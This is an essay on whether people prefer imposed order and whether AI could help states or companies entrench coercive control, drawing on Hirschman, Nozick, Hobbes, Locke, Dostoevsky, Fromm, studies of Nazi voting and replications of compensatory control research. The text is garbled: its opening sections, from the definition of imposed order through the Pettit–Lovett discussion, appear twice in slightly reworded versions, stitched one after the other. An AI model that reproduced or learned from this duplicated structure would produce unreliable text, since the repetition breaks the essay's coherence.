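# Do people prefer imposed order, and can AI entrench coercive control?

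## What it means to prefer imposed order

Imposed order is an arrangement in which some people make and enforce rules for others without giving them a say. Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people want to live that way, want to govern themselves, or will accept authority only on certain terms. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added a second dispute, over what rulers can do. Software can now do some of the watching, sorting and penalising that used to take large staffs, and it may let a state, or a company that runs AI systems, control people more firmly and for longer. Evidence about what people want can leave open what rulers are able to do, and vice versa, but writers often merge the two disputes and treat a public's liking for order as consent to any means of keeping it.

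### Rules, rulers and the way out

"People want order" can mean at least three things, and traffic illustrates how much they differ. One meaning is that people want rules. A driver wants a speed limit and a rule about which side of the road to use, but she may not much mind what the limit is, so long as other drivers are predictable. Someone who would rather settle the rules with her neighbours, and enforce them by complaint and reputation, can also have this preference.

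The same driver may also want a traffic authority to set the limit, watch the roads and fine people. In that case, she wants someone else to make and enforce the rules. She may simply have no time to argue about junctions, and doubt that strangers will keep to a limit if there is no penalty for breaking it. She can still vote out the councillors who appoint the head of the agency, appeal against a fine, or move to another town.

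Suppose she loses all of that. The agency answers to nobody, hears no appeals, and runs the roads everywhere she could live. The limits and fines may be the same as before. A driver who wanted both the rules and the agency can still consistently reject this arrangement, because she has far less recourse if the agency begins to fine her unfairly. She has lost what the economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called voice, which is saying what should change and trying to persuade the others or the leaders, and exit, which is leaving. According to Tufts University's short guide to the book, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, people who can do neither are probably oppressed.

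Many arrangements fall in between. An employee with no influence over her firm may be able to quit, and a citizen who cannot emigrate may have a vote. Exit and voice can also be easy or hard to use. Hirschman at first assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty held people back, while voice typically took time, effort and even money. After the wave of protest that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University, he limited that reasoning to normal times. Exit is plainly harder than voice for someone who would have to give up her house, her language and her relatives.

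A good argument for rules, or for someone to enforce them, does not by itself justify a ruler whom nobody can remove. Even Thomas Hobbes's argument for a common power that keeps people from attacking each other needs further steps to reach that conclusion.

### Coercion and authority

Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. A speeding fine is therefore coercive, but few people object to it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* notes that hardly anyone thinks coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to function without some authorised use of it. Someone who approves of speeding fines accepts some coercion, but that approval doesn't reveal their views on voice or exit.

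The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most influential modern analysis of coercion in 1969. In simplified form, one person coerces another when he aims to stop her doing something, tells her credibly that he will make things worse for her if she does it, and she holds back partly for that reason. Whether he would make things worse depends on the baseline. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Long-lived regimes raise the same difficulty. If a government has jailed its critics for forty years and then frees those who sign a pledge of loyalty, the release can look like generosity and the signatures like support, but only because jailing critics has long been the baseline.

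Nozick's analysis covers coercion that works through the victim's decision, so it leaves out physical restraints such as handcuffs. Scott Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, groups most recent theories with Nozick's as the "pressure" approach, and his alternative starts from what the coercer has the power to enforce. Prison supports his view, since inmates stay inside partly because escape carries a penalty and partly because there is a wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, counting only the penalty is arbitrary from the jailer's side. The wider sense of coercion, which includes force as well as threats, is more useful for AI, because a gate that stays shut for people on a list stops them whatever they believe and however brave they are.

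Authority differs from coercion, and the word has two uses. A de facto authority keeps public order and gets people to obey it, whether or not it has a right to do so. A legitimate authority has a right to command, so its subjects have good reason to obey. Since Max Weber, sociologists have often called a ruler "legitimate" when his subjects accept that he has that right, but philosophers would count this as de facto authority. A claim that a regime "enjoys legitimacy" may therefore describe only its subjects' opinion of it.

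Accounts of de facto authority differ on how much it depends on people's opinion of the ruler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), people generally obey because many of them, or some important group such as state officials, believe the ruler has the right to rule. The encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy* requires only "sufficient acquiescence". Acquiescence means complying with an arrangement one does not prefer because resistance is too burdensome or seems hopeless. The difference matters because a ruler who needs only acquiescence can do without anyone's good opinion, except perhaps that of the people who enforce the ruler's orders.

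The best-known test of legitimacy comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He argues that an authority normally has a claim on someone if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. Traffic engineers who know a junction's crash record easily pass this test, but they would presumably fail it if they began telling drivers whom they could visit. Other philosophers think good results are not enough. A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory against the inhabitants' will and then governs it justly. He concludes that the new rulers lack the right to rule because the inhabitants never consented. Defenders of the results-based view reply that the example is persuasive because it brings to mind real annexations, which are nearly always violent and unjust.

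### Autonomy, domination and entrenchment

Autonomy is making one's own decisions on reasons one accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which concerns whether a person can act on her desires, whereas autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. Philosophers disagree about a woman who, after years of thought and under no pressure, enters a convent where she will obey a superior for life. Some call her autonomous because of how she chose. Others say that nobody who lives under another's command is autonomous, however freely she chose to, and their critics answer that this reserves the word for ways of life the theorist approves of. The first view is more useful for an inquiry into what people want, because the second comes close to ruling out by definition that anyone could autonomously choose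 imposed order.

Domination means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not he uses it. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2019) quotes the political theorist Philip Pettit's standard formula, that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in choices she is in a position to make. A slave owner who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them. An employer who can dismiss his workers at will also dominates them if they have seen him do it to others and now do whatever he tells them. How hard it is to leave also matters, since a worker who could find an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from such an employer.

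Critics complain that the formula is too broad, since any strong person could knock down a weaker one. Gädeke answers by looking at the standing that law and custom give each side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) draws an example from her argument in which a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber briefly has the upper hand, but his society still allows others to own him.

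A disagreement between Pettit and Frank Lovett, another theorist of domination, bears more directly on machines. In his earlier work, Lovett held that rules reduce domination if everyone knows them and they reliably bind the powerful, even if the people subject to them had no part in writing them. Pettit wants those people to have some control over the power itself. An automated traffic authority, for example, might be able to fine drivers only under published rules and treat every car alike. Lovett could count that as progress, but Pettit would consider the drivers dominated as long as someone else could rewrite the rules without them. I think most readers would agree that the history of racial segregation favours Pettit, because laws that one group writes for another can be perfectly clear and still leave the second group at the first group's mercy.

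## What it means to prefer imposed order

Imposed order is an arrangement in which someone makes and enforces rules for other people without giving them a say. Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people want to live that way, want to govern themselves, or will accept authority only on certain terms. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added a second dispute, over whether it could let a state, or a company that runs AI systems, control people more firmly and for longer. Software can now do some of the watching, sorting and penalising that used to take large staffs. Because the first dispute is about what people want and the second is about what rulers can do, answering one may not settle the other. Writers often conflate them by treating a public that likes order as having agreed to any means of keeping it.

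### Rules, rulers and the way out

"People want order" can mean at least three quite different things. One is that people want rules. In traffic, for example, a driver wants a speed limit and a rule about which side of the road to use, but she may not much mind what the limit is, so long as other drivers are predictable. Someone can want rules in this sense and still prefer to settle them with her neighbours and enforce them through complaint and reputation.

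The same driver may also want someone else to make and enforce the rules, such as a traffic authority that sets the limit, watches the roads and fines people. She may simply have no time to argue about junctions, and doubt that strangers will keep to a limit if there is no penalty for breaking it. She can still vote out the councillors who appoint the head of the agency, appeal against a fine, or move to another town.

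Suppose she loses all of that. The agency answers to nobody, hears no appeals, and runs the roads everywhere she could live. Even if the limits and fines stay the same, a driver who wanted both the rules and the agency can consistently reject this arrangement, because she now has no remedy if the agency begins to fine her unfairly. She has lost what the economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called voice and exit. Voice is saying what should change and trying to persuade the other members or the leaders, and exit is leaving. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to the book, describes being unable to do either as a sign of oppression.

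Many arrangements fall in between. An employee with no influence over her firm may be able to quit, and a citizen who cannot emigrate may have a vote. Exit and voice also vary in how much they demand of people. Hirschman at first treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice, except where loyalty holds people back, and voice as typically taking time, effort and even money. He later limited that reasoning to normal times, after the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings. Exit is plainly the harder option for someone who would have to give up her house, language and relatives.

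A good argument for rules, or for an enforcer, is not by itself a good argument for a ruler whom nobody can remove. Even Thomas Hobbes's case for a common power that keeps people from attacking each other needs further steps to justify such a ruler.

### Coercion and authority

Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. A speeding fine is therefore coercive, though few people object to it for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, hardly anyone thinks coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to function without some authorised use of it. Someone who approves of speeding fines accepts some coercion, but that approval doesn't show what they think about voice or exit.

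The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most influential modern analysis of coercion in 1969. In simplified form, one person coerces another when he aims to stop her doing something, tells her credibly that he will make things worse for her if she does it, and she holds back partly for that reason. What counts as "worse" depends on the baseline. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Long-lived regimes raise the same difficulty. If a government has jailed its critics for forty years and then frees those who sign a pledge of loyalty, the release can look like generosity and the signatures like support, but only because jailing critics has become the baseline.

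Nozick's analysis explains coercion through its effect on the victim's decision, so it leaves out physical restraints such as handcuffs. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Scott Anderson (2010) groups the vast majority of recent theories with Nozick's as the "pressure" approach. His own alternative gives more weight to the coercer's power to enforce. Prison supports his view, since inmates stay inside partly because escape carries a penalty and partly because there is a wall, and it would be odd to count only the penalty. The wider sense of coercion, which covers force as well as threats, is the relevant one for AI, because a gate that stays shut for people on a list will stop them regardless of their beliefs or courage.

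Authority differs from coercion, and the word has two uses. A de facto authority keeps public order and gets people to obey it, whether or not it has a right to command. A legitimate authority has that right, so its subjects have good reason to obey. Theorists outside political philosophy, including Max Weber, have often called a ruler legitimate if his subjects accept that he has this right. Most philosophers would call such a ruler a de facto authority, so a claim that a regime "enjoys legitimacy" may describe only its subjects' opinion of it.

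Under de facto authority, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), people generally obey because many of them, or some important group such as state officials, believe the ruler has the right to rule. The encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy* sets a weaker condition, requiring only "sufficient acquiescence". Acquiescence here means complying with an arrangement one does not prefer, because resistance would require too much sacrifice or seems hopeless. Rulers who need only acquiescence can do without anyone's good opinion, at least outside the group that enforces their rule.

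The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed an influential test of legitimacy. An authority normally has a claim on someone if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. A traffic agency that knows a junction's crash record easily passes this test, but it would presumably fail if it told drivers whom they could visit. Other philosophers think good results are not enough. A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour's territory against the inhabitants' will and then governs it justly. He concludes that the new rulers still lack the right to rule because the inhabitants never consented. Defenders of the results-based view reply that the example is persuasive only because real annexations are nearly always violent and unjust.

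### Autonomy, domination and entrenchment

Autonomy is making one's own decisions for reasons one accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the usual distinction between autonomy and freedom, which is that freedom concerns whether a person can act on her desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are her own. Philosophers disagree about whether a woman is autonomous if, after years of thought and under no pressure, she enters a convent where she will obey a superior for life. Some say she is, because of how she chose. Others say that nobody under such command is autonomous, however freely she entered it, and their critics answer that this reserves the word for ways of life the theorist approves of. The first view is more useful for studying what people want, because the second comes close to ruling out by definition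 that anyone could live autonomously under imposed order.

Domination is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not he uses it. Dorothea Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes the political theorist Philip Pettit's standard formula, that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "on an arbitrary basis", in certain choices she is in a position to make. A slave owner who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them. An employer who can dismiss workers at will also dominates them if they have seen him do it to others and now do whatever he tells them. It also matters how hard it is to leave, since a worker who could find an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from him.

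Critics complain that the formula covers too much, since any strong person could knock down a weaker one. Gädeke responds by looking at the standing that law and custom give each side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. Although he briefly has power over the slaveholder, his society still allows others to own him.

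A disagreement between Pettit and Frank Lovett, another theorist of domination, bears more directly on machines. In his earlier work, Lovett held that rules reduce domination if everyone knows them and they reliably bind the powerful, even if the people subject to that power had no part in writing them. Pettit wants those people to have some control over the power itself. An automated traffic authority might be able to fine drivers only under published rules and treat every car alike. Lovett could count that as progress. On Pettit's view, anyone who can rewrite the rules without the drivers still dominates them. Racial segregation in the American South is a strong case for Pettit's view, because laws that one group writes for another can be clear and still leave the second group at the first one's mercy.

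Something like this machine already exists in some warehouses and delivery firms. According to the economist Yanis Varoufakis, algorithms there have replaced human supervisors. They assign the workload, and they cut the hours of workers who fall short, or dismiss them. The workers typically cannot contest these decisions. Some philosophers hold that a system can dominate people without any dominator behind it. Pettit and Lovett insist that only agents dominate, which would mean that the firm dominates its workers through the software. Their view is useful in practice because it directs attention to the operator, the company or agency that runs an AI system and decides who may use it and for what. Workers can sue an operator or strike against it.

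Entrenchment is about how long power lasts. American legal scholarship uses the term in a narrow sense. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes it as the ways incumbents insulate themselves and their favoured policies from normal democratic change. Some are formal, such as changes to election law or to the procedure for amending a constitution. Others are functional, such as policies that strengthen the incumbents' allies. The idea has to be wider to cover rulers who never face an election. A ruler's hold on power becomes entrenched as the ruler becomes harder to remove by revolt, coup, election, succession or outside pressure. Domination does not imply entrenchment, because a government with sweeping emergency powers can dominate its citizens for a year and then lose office.

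### Why obedience and survey answers prove little

Nearly everyone stops at red lights, but for different reasons. Some drivers agree with the rule, some have never thought about it, and some fear the fine, so their compliance doesn't show that they like the traffic authority. David Hume made the same point with the example of a man who was carried onto a ship against his will and whose only alternative to obeying the captain is to jump into the sea. We can't sensibly treat his staying on board as consent to the captain's authority.

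The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority lists Simmons's conditions for silence or staying put to count as consent. Everyone must understand that the behaviour will count as consent, it must be clear how and when to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be prohibitive. Ordinary obedience to a state rarely meets all of these conditions. Defenders of tacit consent reply that promises made to escape something terrible often do bind, as when a soldier agrees to lay down his arms if the enemy will spare him. That reply may well defend the obligation to obey, but a binding promise isn't evidence of preference, since the soldier can keep his word and still detest the victor.

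Shows of enthusiasm are also weak evidence that people prefer imposed order. The Czech dissident Václav Havel described a grocer under communist rule who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. The grocer signals cooperation and helps extend the regime's reach, but a passer-by can't tell from the slogans what he thinks.

Surveys can ask people directly whether they prefer order, but a respondent who agrees that "the country needs order" may be thinking of speed limits or of a ruler who cannot be removed, and her answer commits her to nothing. She may also be hiding her view. Social scientists call it preference falsification when people publicly state a preference they do not hold, usually out of fear. The threat need not be prison, since John Stuart Mill thought social intolerance was enough to make people disguise their opinions. People may also form adaptive preferences by adjusting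 their wants to the options they have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. These preferences are harder to detect than lies because the respondent is sincere.

Better evidence would come from a choice between real alternatives, made without fear, in which people must give something up to get the arrangement they want. For example, a person might choose between a group with a central enforcer and a group whose members police one another. Both groups must be open to her, and nobody who could punish her should learn what she picked. The sacrifice should be large enough that she would not make it on a whim. If she has to give something up only when she refuses the enforcer, the result measures how much she is able to give up to resist. Even then, if she picks an enforcer she can leave next week, she has shown that she wants an enforcer, but her choice is weak evidence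 that she would want a ruler she couldn't leave. If she picks a ruler she can't leave, she has shown that she went in willingly, but the fact that she stays can't show whether she still wants to.

### How the two questions connect

John Locke thought that a ruler's power needs the consent of the governed to be stable as well as justified. If he was right about stability, what people want limits what rulers can do, and AI might change that limit.

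If many people welcome imposed order in the strongest sense, public refusal is a weak check on a ruler who has AI. Few would refuse, so any restraint would have to come from courts, rivals or foreign states. If most people do not welcome it, the ruler must coerce them. That has usually required many helpers, who might themselves refuse, so the question is whether AI makes coercion easy enough to sustain.

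Crowds have brought governments down, even though citizens rarely have an organisation that could overrule their government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination describes a class of students who could chase their professor out of the room. No student expects the others to follow if she charges the lectern, so the professor is safe. Citizens who dislike their ruler are in the same position until each has some reason to think that others will join. A ruler can therefore survive wide dislike by keeping that expectation from forming, without changing anyone's mind about him.

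Many people probably fall between the two suppositions and would accept a strong authority on certain conditions, such as that it keeps the streets safe and treats them fairly. Their refusal acts as a check only once the authority breaks those conditions. Entrenchment is most dangerous for these people. A driver who votes for the unremovable traffic agency after a winter of bad accidents may change her mind ten years later, when her vote no longer counts.

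## The view that people want order imposed on them

There are two different arguments that people want a ruler. Thomas Hobbes held that a sensible person accepts a ruler, whether or not she likes being ruled, because of how others would behave if nobody ruled them. Fyodor Dostoevsky and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm described people as finding freedom hard to bear and being relieved to give it up. Social psychologists have since run experiments on a milder form of the second idea.

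### Hobbes's route to a sovereign

Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English civil wars were ending, starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, and his evidence, which seems at least partly a joke, is that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom. Because nobody is hopelessly outmatched, people have little reason to give way, and two people who want the same field become enemies.

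Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, "diffidence" (distrust), and the pursuit of reputation. Distrust matters most to the argument because it sets peaceful people against each other. Suppose a farmer wants nothing beyond her own field. She knows that some people enjoy conquest and grow stronger with each success, so if she only defends herself, she will one day face a force she can't beat. Her safest course is to strike first. Her neighbours can reason the same way about her, so a few aggressive people are enough to make everyone else dangerous.

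Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, much as a spell of bad weather includes the dry hours. He says nobody plants or builds in it, because someone else may take the proceeds. He reminds readers who doubt that people are so untrusting that they lock their doors at night, and their chests inside their own houses, although laws and armed officers protect them. This example supports him less than it seems to, because a lock is a cheap defence that threatens nobody, and where such defences work, a farmer has little reason to attack first. Hobbes also admits that kings live in permanent distrust of one another, with forts and spies along their frontiers, while their subjects carry on working. His better evidence is civil war, which shows how people who once lived under a peaceful government behave when it collapses.

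Hobbes thinks reason shows people the terms of peace, such as justice and treating others as they would want to be treated, but that agreeing to those terms isn't enough to stop the fighting. Whoever keeps them first puts himself at the mercy of those who don't, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argues that a small band can't protect its members because a slightly larger one will overrun it, and that people in a large crowd get in each other's way if each follows his own judgment. Choosing a commander for a single war isn't enough either, because people fall out once they have won it. Bees and ants manage without a ruler, but Hobbes says that, unlike people, they don't compete for honour or think they could govern better.

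The remaining solution is for everyone to give up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. Each person then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace. The subjects make this promise to one another, and in chapter 18 Hobbes stresses that the sovereign promises nothing. If he had made terms with his subjects, they might accuse him of breaking them, and there would be no judge above both sides to settle the dispute. They would have to fight it out, which is what they set up a sovereign to avoid. Hobbes therefore concludes that the enforcer they need must be a ruler whom nobody may remove.

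Many rulers took power by conquest, and their subjects promised obedience out of fear. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that such a promise can still bind. Where there is no government, a man who promises his captor a ransom owes the money, because he got his life in return. In chapter 20 he adds that people who set up a sovereign voluntarily also act out of fear, but of each other. If fear cancelled promises, no government would have a claim to anyone's obedience. But he holds that nobody can promise not to resist being killed, and that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them.

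Hobbes's argument is about what people have reason to do. He says that men "who naturally love liberty, and dominion over others" accept restraint because they foresee what will happen without it. They obey in order to stay alive and live in some comfort. Someone who could be just as safe while keeping a vote or a right of appeal would have no reason of Hobbes's kind to give it up. So his case for an irremovable ruler depends on whether a less restrictive arrangement would work. Experimenters have tested one small part of that question with the public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot.

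### Polecats, foxes and lions

Locke, in *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), accepts that people need a common judge. He holds that people are in political society if they share a law and a court to which they can appeal, and that otherwise they are still in the state of nature. An absolute prince judges his own disputes with his subjects, so they remain in the state of nature with respect to him. Locke thinks this leaves them worse off than they would be without a ruler, because a man in the ordinary state of nature may at least judge for himself whether he has been wronged and defend himself as best he can. The prince's subjects may do neither, and the person they face is "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power".

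In section 93 Locke compares those who submit to an absolute monarch to people who take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes, "but are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He grants that absolute monarchs keep the peace between their subjects, but compares this to a farmer who, for his own profit, stops his working animals from hurting each other.

Hobbes anticipated much of this. He argues in chapter 19 that a monarch's private interest coincides with the public's, since no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. He could accept the comparison with the farmer and say that the animals are still better off than in the wild. He concedes that people can imagine many evils resulting from unlimited power, but thinks the worst any government does to its people in general is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. He also argues against any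 limit on the sovereign's power, because anyone strong enough to restrain the sovereign would be the real sovereign, and the same worry would then apply to him.

Constitutional government casts doubt on that last argument's assumption that one person or body must have the final say. A court can strike down a law without commanding any soldiers, and ministers who lose an election usually leave office even though no stronger army is waiting to remove them. Each body depends on others that might not support it in a dispute. Hobbes would have expected such arrangements to break down into war. Some have, but others have lasted for generations, so unlimited power can't be the only way out of the predicament he described.

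He is more convincing when he claims only that people in the middle of a massacre may reasonably put off setting terms and accept any ruler who can end it. Locke objects that they may be unable to set terms later.

### Freedom as a burden

Hobbes's subjects give up their liberty with regret, but in Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story about people who are glad to give it up. Christ returns to earth in Seville during the Inquisition, and the Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal, arrests him and explains that he is no longer wanted. The cardinal argues from the three temptations that Christ refused in the wilderness. Christ refused to turn stones into bread because he wanted people to follow him freely, but the cardinal says hungry people will give their freedom to whoever feeds them. Christ also refused to throw himself from the temple to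 prove who he was, though the cardinal believes people would rather have certainty than decide good and evil for themselves. When Christ refused the kingdoms of the earth, the cardinal says, he ignored people's longing to worship the same thing together, which has led them to slaughter each other over whose god it should be. The cardinal concludes that freedom on Christ's terms suits only a few strong people, and that the Church has taken charge of everyone else out of pity.

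The speech is still the most powerful statement of the view, partly because the cardinal seems to mean it kindly. But it is fiction, and Dostoevsky did not share the cardinal's opinions. The cardinal also admits that he and his colleagues rule by deceit, claiming Christ's name after abandoning his teaching, and that their subjects believe they are freer than ever. If people were really eager to give up their freedom, their rulers would not need to hide the loss from them. Obedience in exchange for bread also proves little about whether people want to be ruled, because starving people will obey in order to eat.

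Fromm offered a historical explanation of the same longing in *Escape from Freedom* (1941). A medieval craftsman had few choices, but he had a settled place in a guild, a parish and a social rank. The growth of markets and the Reformation loosened those ties. People gained what Fromm called "freedom from", the absence of outside restraint, without necessarily gaining "freedom to", the ability to live by their own thoughts and feelings and to connect with others through love and work. Someone with only the first kind of freedom is alone, responsible for himself and has little power over the economic forces he depends on to live. This isolation makes him anxious. Submitting to a leader can relieve the anxiety, because the leader tells him what to think and makes him part of something powerful.

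Fromm thought that people who submit in this way also want to dominate those below them. He called this the authoritarian character, and psychologists later tried to measure it with questionnaires. He described two other escapes. Some people destroy whatever makes them feel powerless. Others conform, absorbing the opinions around them and taking them for their own, which he considered common in democracies. He recommended none of the three, and he thought that submission hides isolation without curing it. If he was right, the longing for a leader is real, but it is a symptom of isolation that something else would treat better.

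### Who supported the Nazis

Fromm applied his theory to Germany, where it can be partly checked. He thought that the lower middle class (small shopkeepers, artisans and office workers) took up Nazism eagerly because defeat, inflation and the fall of the monarchy had wrecked its security and pride. He believed that workers and the liberal and Catholic middle classes mostly gave in without enthusiasm. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to about 37 per cent in July 1932, the party's highest in a fully free election. Because the ballot was secret and there were no modern opinion polls, historians have to infer who voted Nazi from each district's results and what they know about its residents.

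Their results only partly fit Fromm's account. Richard Hamilton, in *Who Voted for Hitler?* (1982), found that in the large cities the Nazi vote tended to be highest in the wealthiest districts, where few of Fromm's anxious shopkeepers lived. Jürgen Falter, in *Hitlers Wähler* (1991), found that workers cast a large part of the Nazi vote and that religion divided voters more sharply than class, with Catholics much less likely than Protestants to support the party. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008), by Gary King and three colleagues, found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis did especially well among people who were poor but in little danger of losing a job, such as the self-employed and those who worked in a family business. This group includes Fromm's shopkeepers, but King and his colleagues argue that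 these voters had been hurt by the Depression and were voting against the parties they blamed for it, rather than fleeing from freedom.

Isolation, the first step in Fromm's explanation, faces a more serious problem. Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017), counted the clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities. People joined the Nazi Party faster in places with more associations, whether these were veterans' groups, choirs or animal breeders' societies. The party apparently spread through people who knew each other. A defender of Fromm could reply that people in a choir may still be lonely, but without an independent measure of loneliness, that reply would protect the theory from almost any finding. The Catholic vote fits his theory better, since Catholics had kept more of the old communal ties that he thought protected people.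 But Catholic bishops had warned their congregations against the Nazis, so some of those voters may have resisted the party out of loyalty to another authority, the Church.

### Putting the loss of control to the test

In *God and the government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) proposed a more modest mechanism that they could test in a laboratory. Their theory, later called compensatory control theory, holds that people need to believe that events are not random. Feeling in control of their own lives is one way to maintain that belief. When that feeling weakens, people rely more on something outside themselves that seems to keep order, such as a god or a government.

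In their first study, participants described a recent pleasant event that they either had or had not controlled. Using only pleasant events was meant to rule out bad mood as the explanation. Half of the participants then rated their belief in a God who controls what happens in the universe, and the other half in God as a creator. Participants who recalled a lack of control reported stronger belief in a controlling God, but not in a creator, which suggested that the control was what appealed to them.

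Other studies in the paper dealt with government. In one experiment, Kay and colleagues found that lowering people's sense of control made them defend their social and political system more. In survey data from 67 countries, people who felt less in control of their lives were also more supportive of government control. Material need could also explain that pattern, since someone with little control over her income may want the state to provide a doctor or a pension. The paper also reported two limits on these effects, according to a summary on the religion website Patheos (2009). The link with support for government disappeared where governments were corrupt, and only people who trusted their government responded to a loss of control by resisting change.

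The classic demonstration, a study of belief in God, had only nine people in each group. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) calculated that a study of that size had at most a 17 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as later reviews suggest. They also pooled the original study with later tests of the same effect. The combined result favoured the theory, but individual results varied widely, most of the samples had fewer than fifty people, and the only really convincing result came from a conference poster.

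They then repeated the experiment with 829 adults in the Netherlands and the United States. Reviewers approved the hypotheses and planned analysis before data collection, and Kay was on the team. Belief in a controlling God did not rise. On a seven-point scale, Americans who had recalled a lack of control averaged 3.37, compared with 3.20 for the others. In the Netherlands, the small difference was in the opposite direction, 2.55 compared with 2.76. The American data were about eleven times as likely if the memory task had no effect as if it had one, and the Dutch data were about five times as likely.

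The replication could not properly test the theory, because the memory task did not change how much control participants felt they had over their lives in general. They followed the instructions, and those in the "no control" group described events that they rated as outside their control, but the events were often trivial. One American wrote about a neighbour who quietly paid for everyone's dinner, which seems unlikely to make anyone turn to a god or a strong government. Kay's original paper had relied on a separate pilot study to show that the task worked. The replication therefore removes the best-known evidence for the theory, but it doesn't show how people respond when they really do lose control of their lives.

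Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, also found no effect of threatened control on any of their main measures in seven experiments. They reanalyzed an earlier review of the field and found strong signs that journals had left out failed experiments and published successful ones. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, correcting for this cut the average effect from a correlation of 0.26 to about 0.19, which is modest but not zero.

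The replication did find that Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a correlation of about −0.14), but it found no such link among the Dutch. The researchers suggest that Dutch people may look to the government or to science instead, though they didn't test this. Among Americans, the belief could also cause the feeling, since people who think God directs events have good reason to feel less in control of their own lives.

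The studies of government matter more for political authority, but researchers have checked them less. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed study of belief in God. Related work is inconclusive. Anderson and Reedy (2019), in *Compensatory Control Theory and Public Opinion on Nuclear Policy*, used a national survey to test whether the theory explains Americans' views of the government's role in storing nuclear waste, and found mixed support. An experiment in *Political change as group-based control* suggests the opposite of the theory. Participants prompted to think about lacking control supported a long-established party less than those prompted to think about having control, although neither group differed clearly from a neutral one. Perhaps people who feel helpless want someone new in charge, as many German voters did in 1932.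 That would still be a wish for order of some kind, but it would reduce support for the current rulers.

### Order on whose behalf?

The idea remains plausible, but its experimental support is weak and the correlations behind it differ from country to country. It may also be less universal than it sounds. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote, notes that most of the research comes from Western countries. It suggests that losing personal control may be less threatening where people think of their actions as belonging partly to their family or group.

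Gibbs and colleagues treat order as something people need so that they can pursue their own goals. In research they describe, job applicants who felt a loss of control found a structured job more appealing and felt more confident of finding work. In another study, members of ethnic minorities in Canada were more motivated to pursue their long-term goals after reading that their society was becoming fairer. These people wanted to know what would result from their actions. So even if the theory is right, a ruler who acts on whim gives people less of the order they need, however strong he is.

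It also seems to matter whether people think the source of order is on their side. Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, describe people as turning to outside systems that they believe act on their behalf. Gibbs and colleagues provide some evidence against this, reporting that people who feel little control are also more inclined to believe in conspiracies by hostile groups, as if they preferred a malevolent plan to none. But believing that enemies run the world is different from wanting them to. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* treats such theories as probably a last resort, since people favour sources of control that don't threaten them in other ways.

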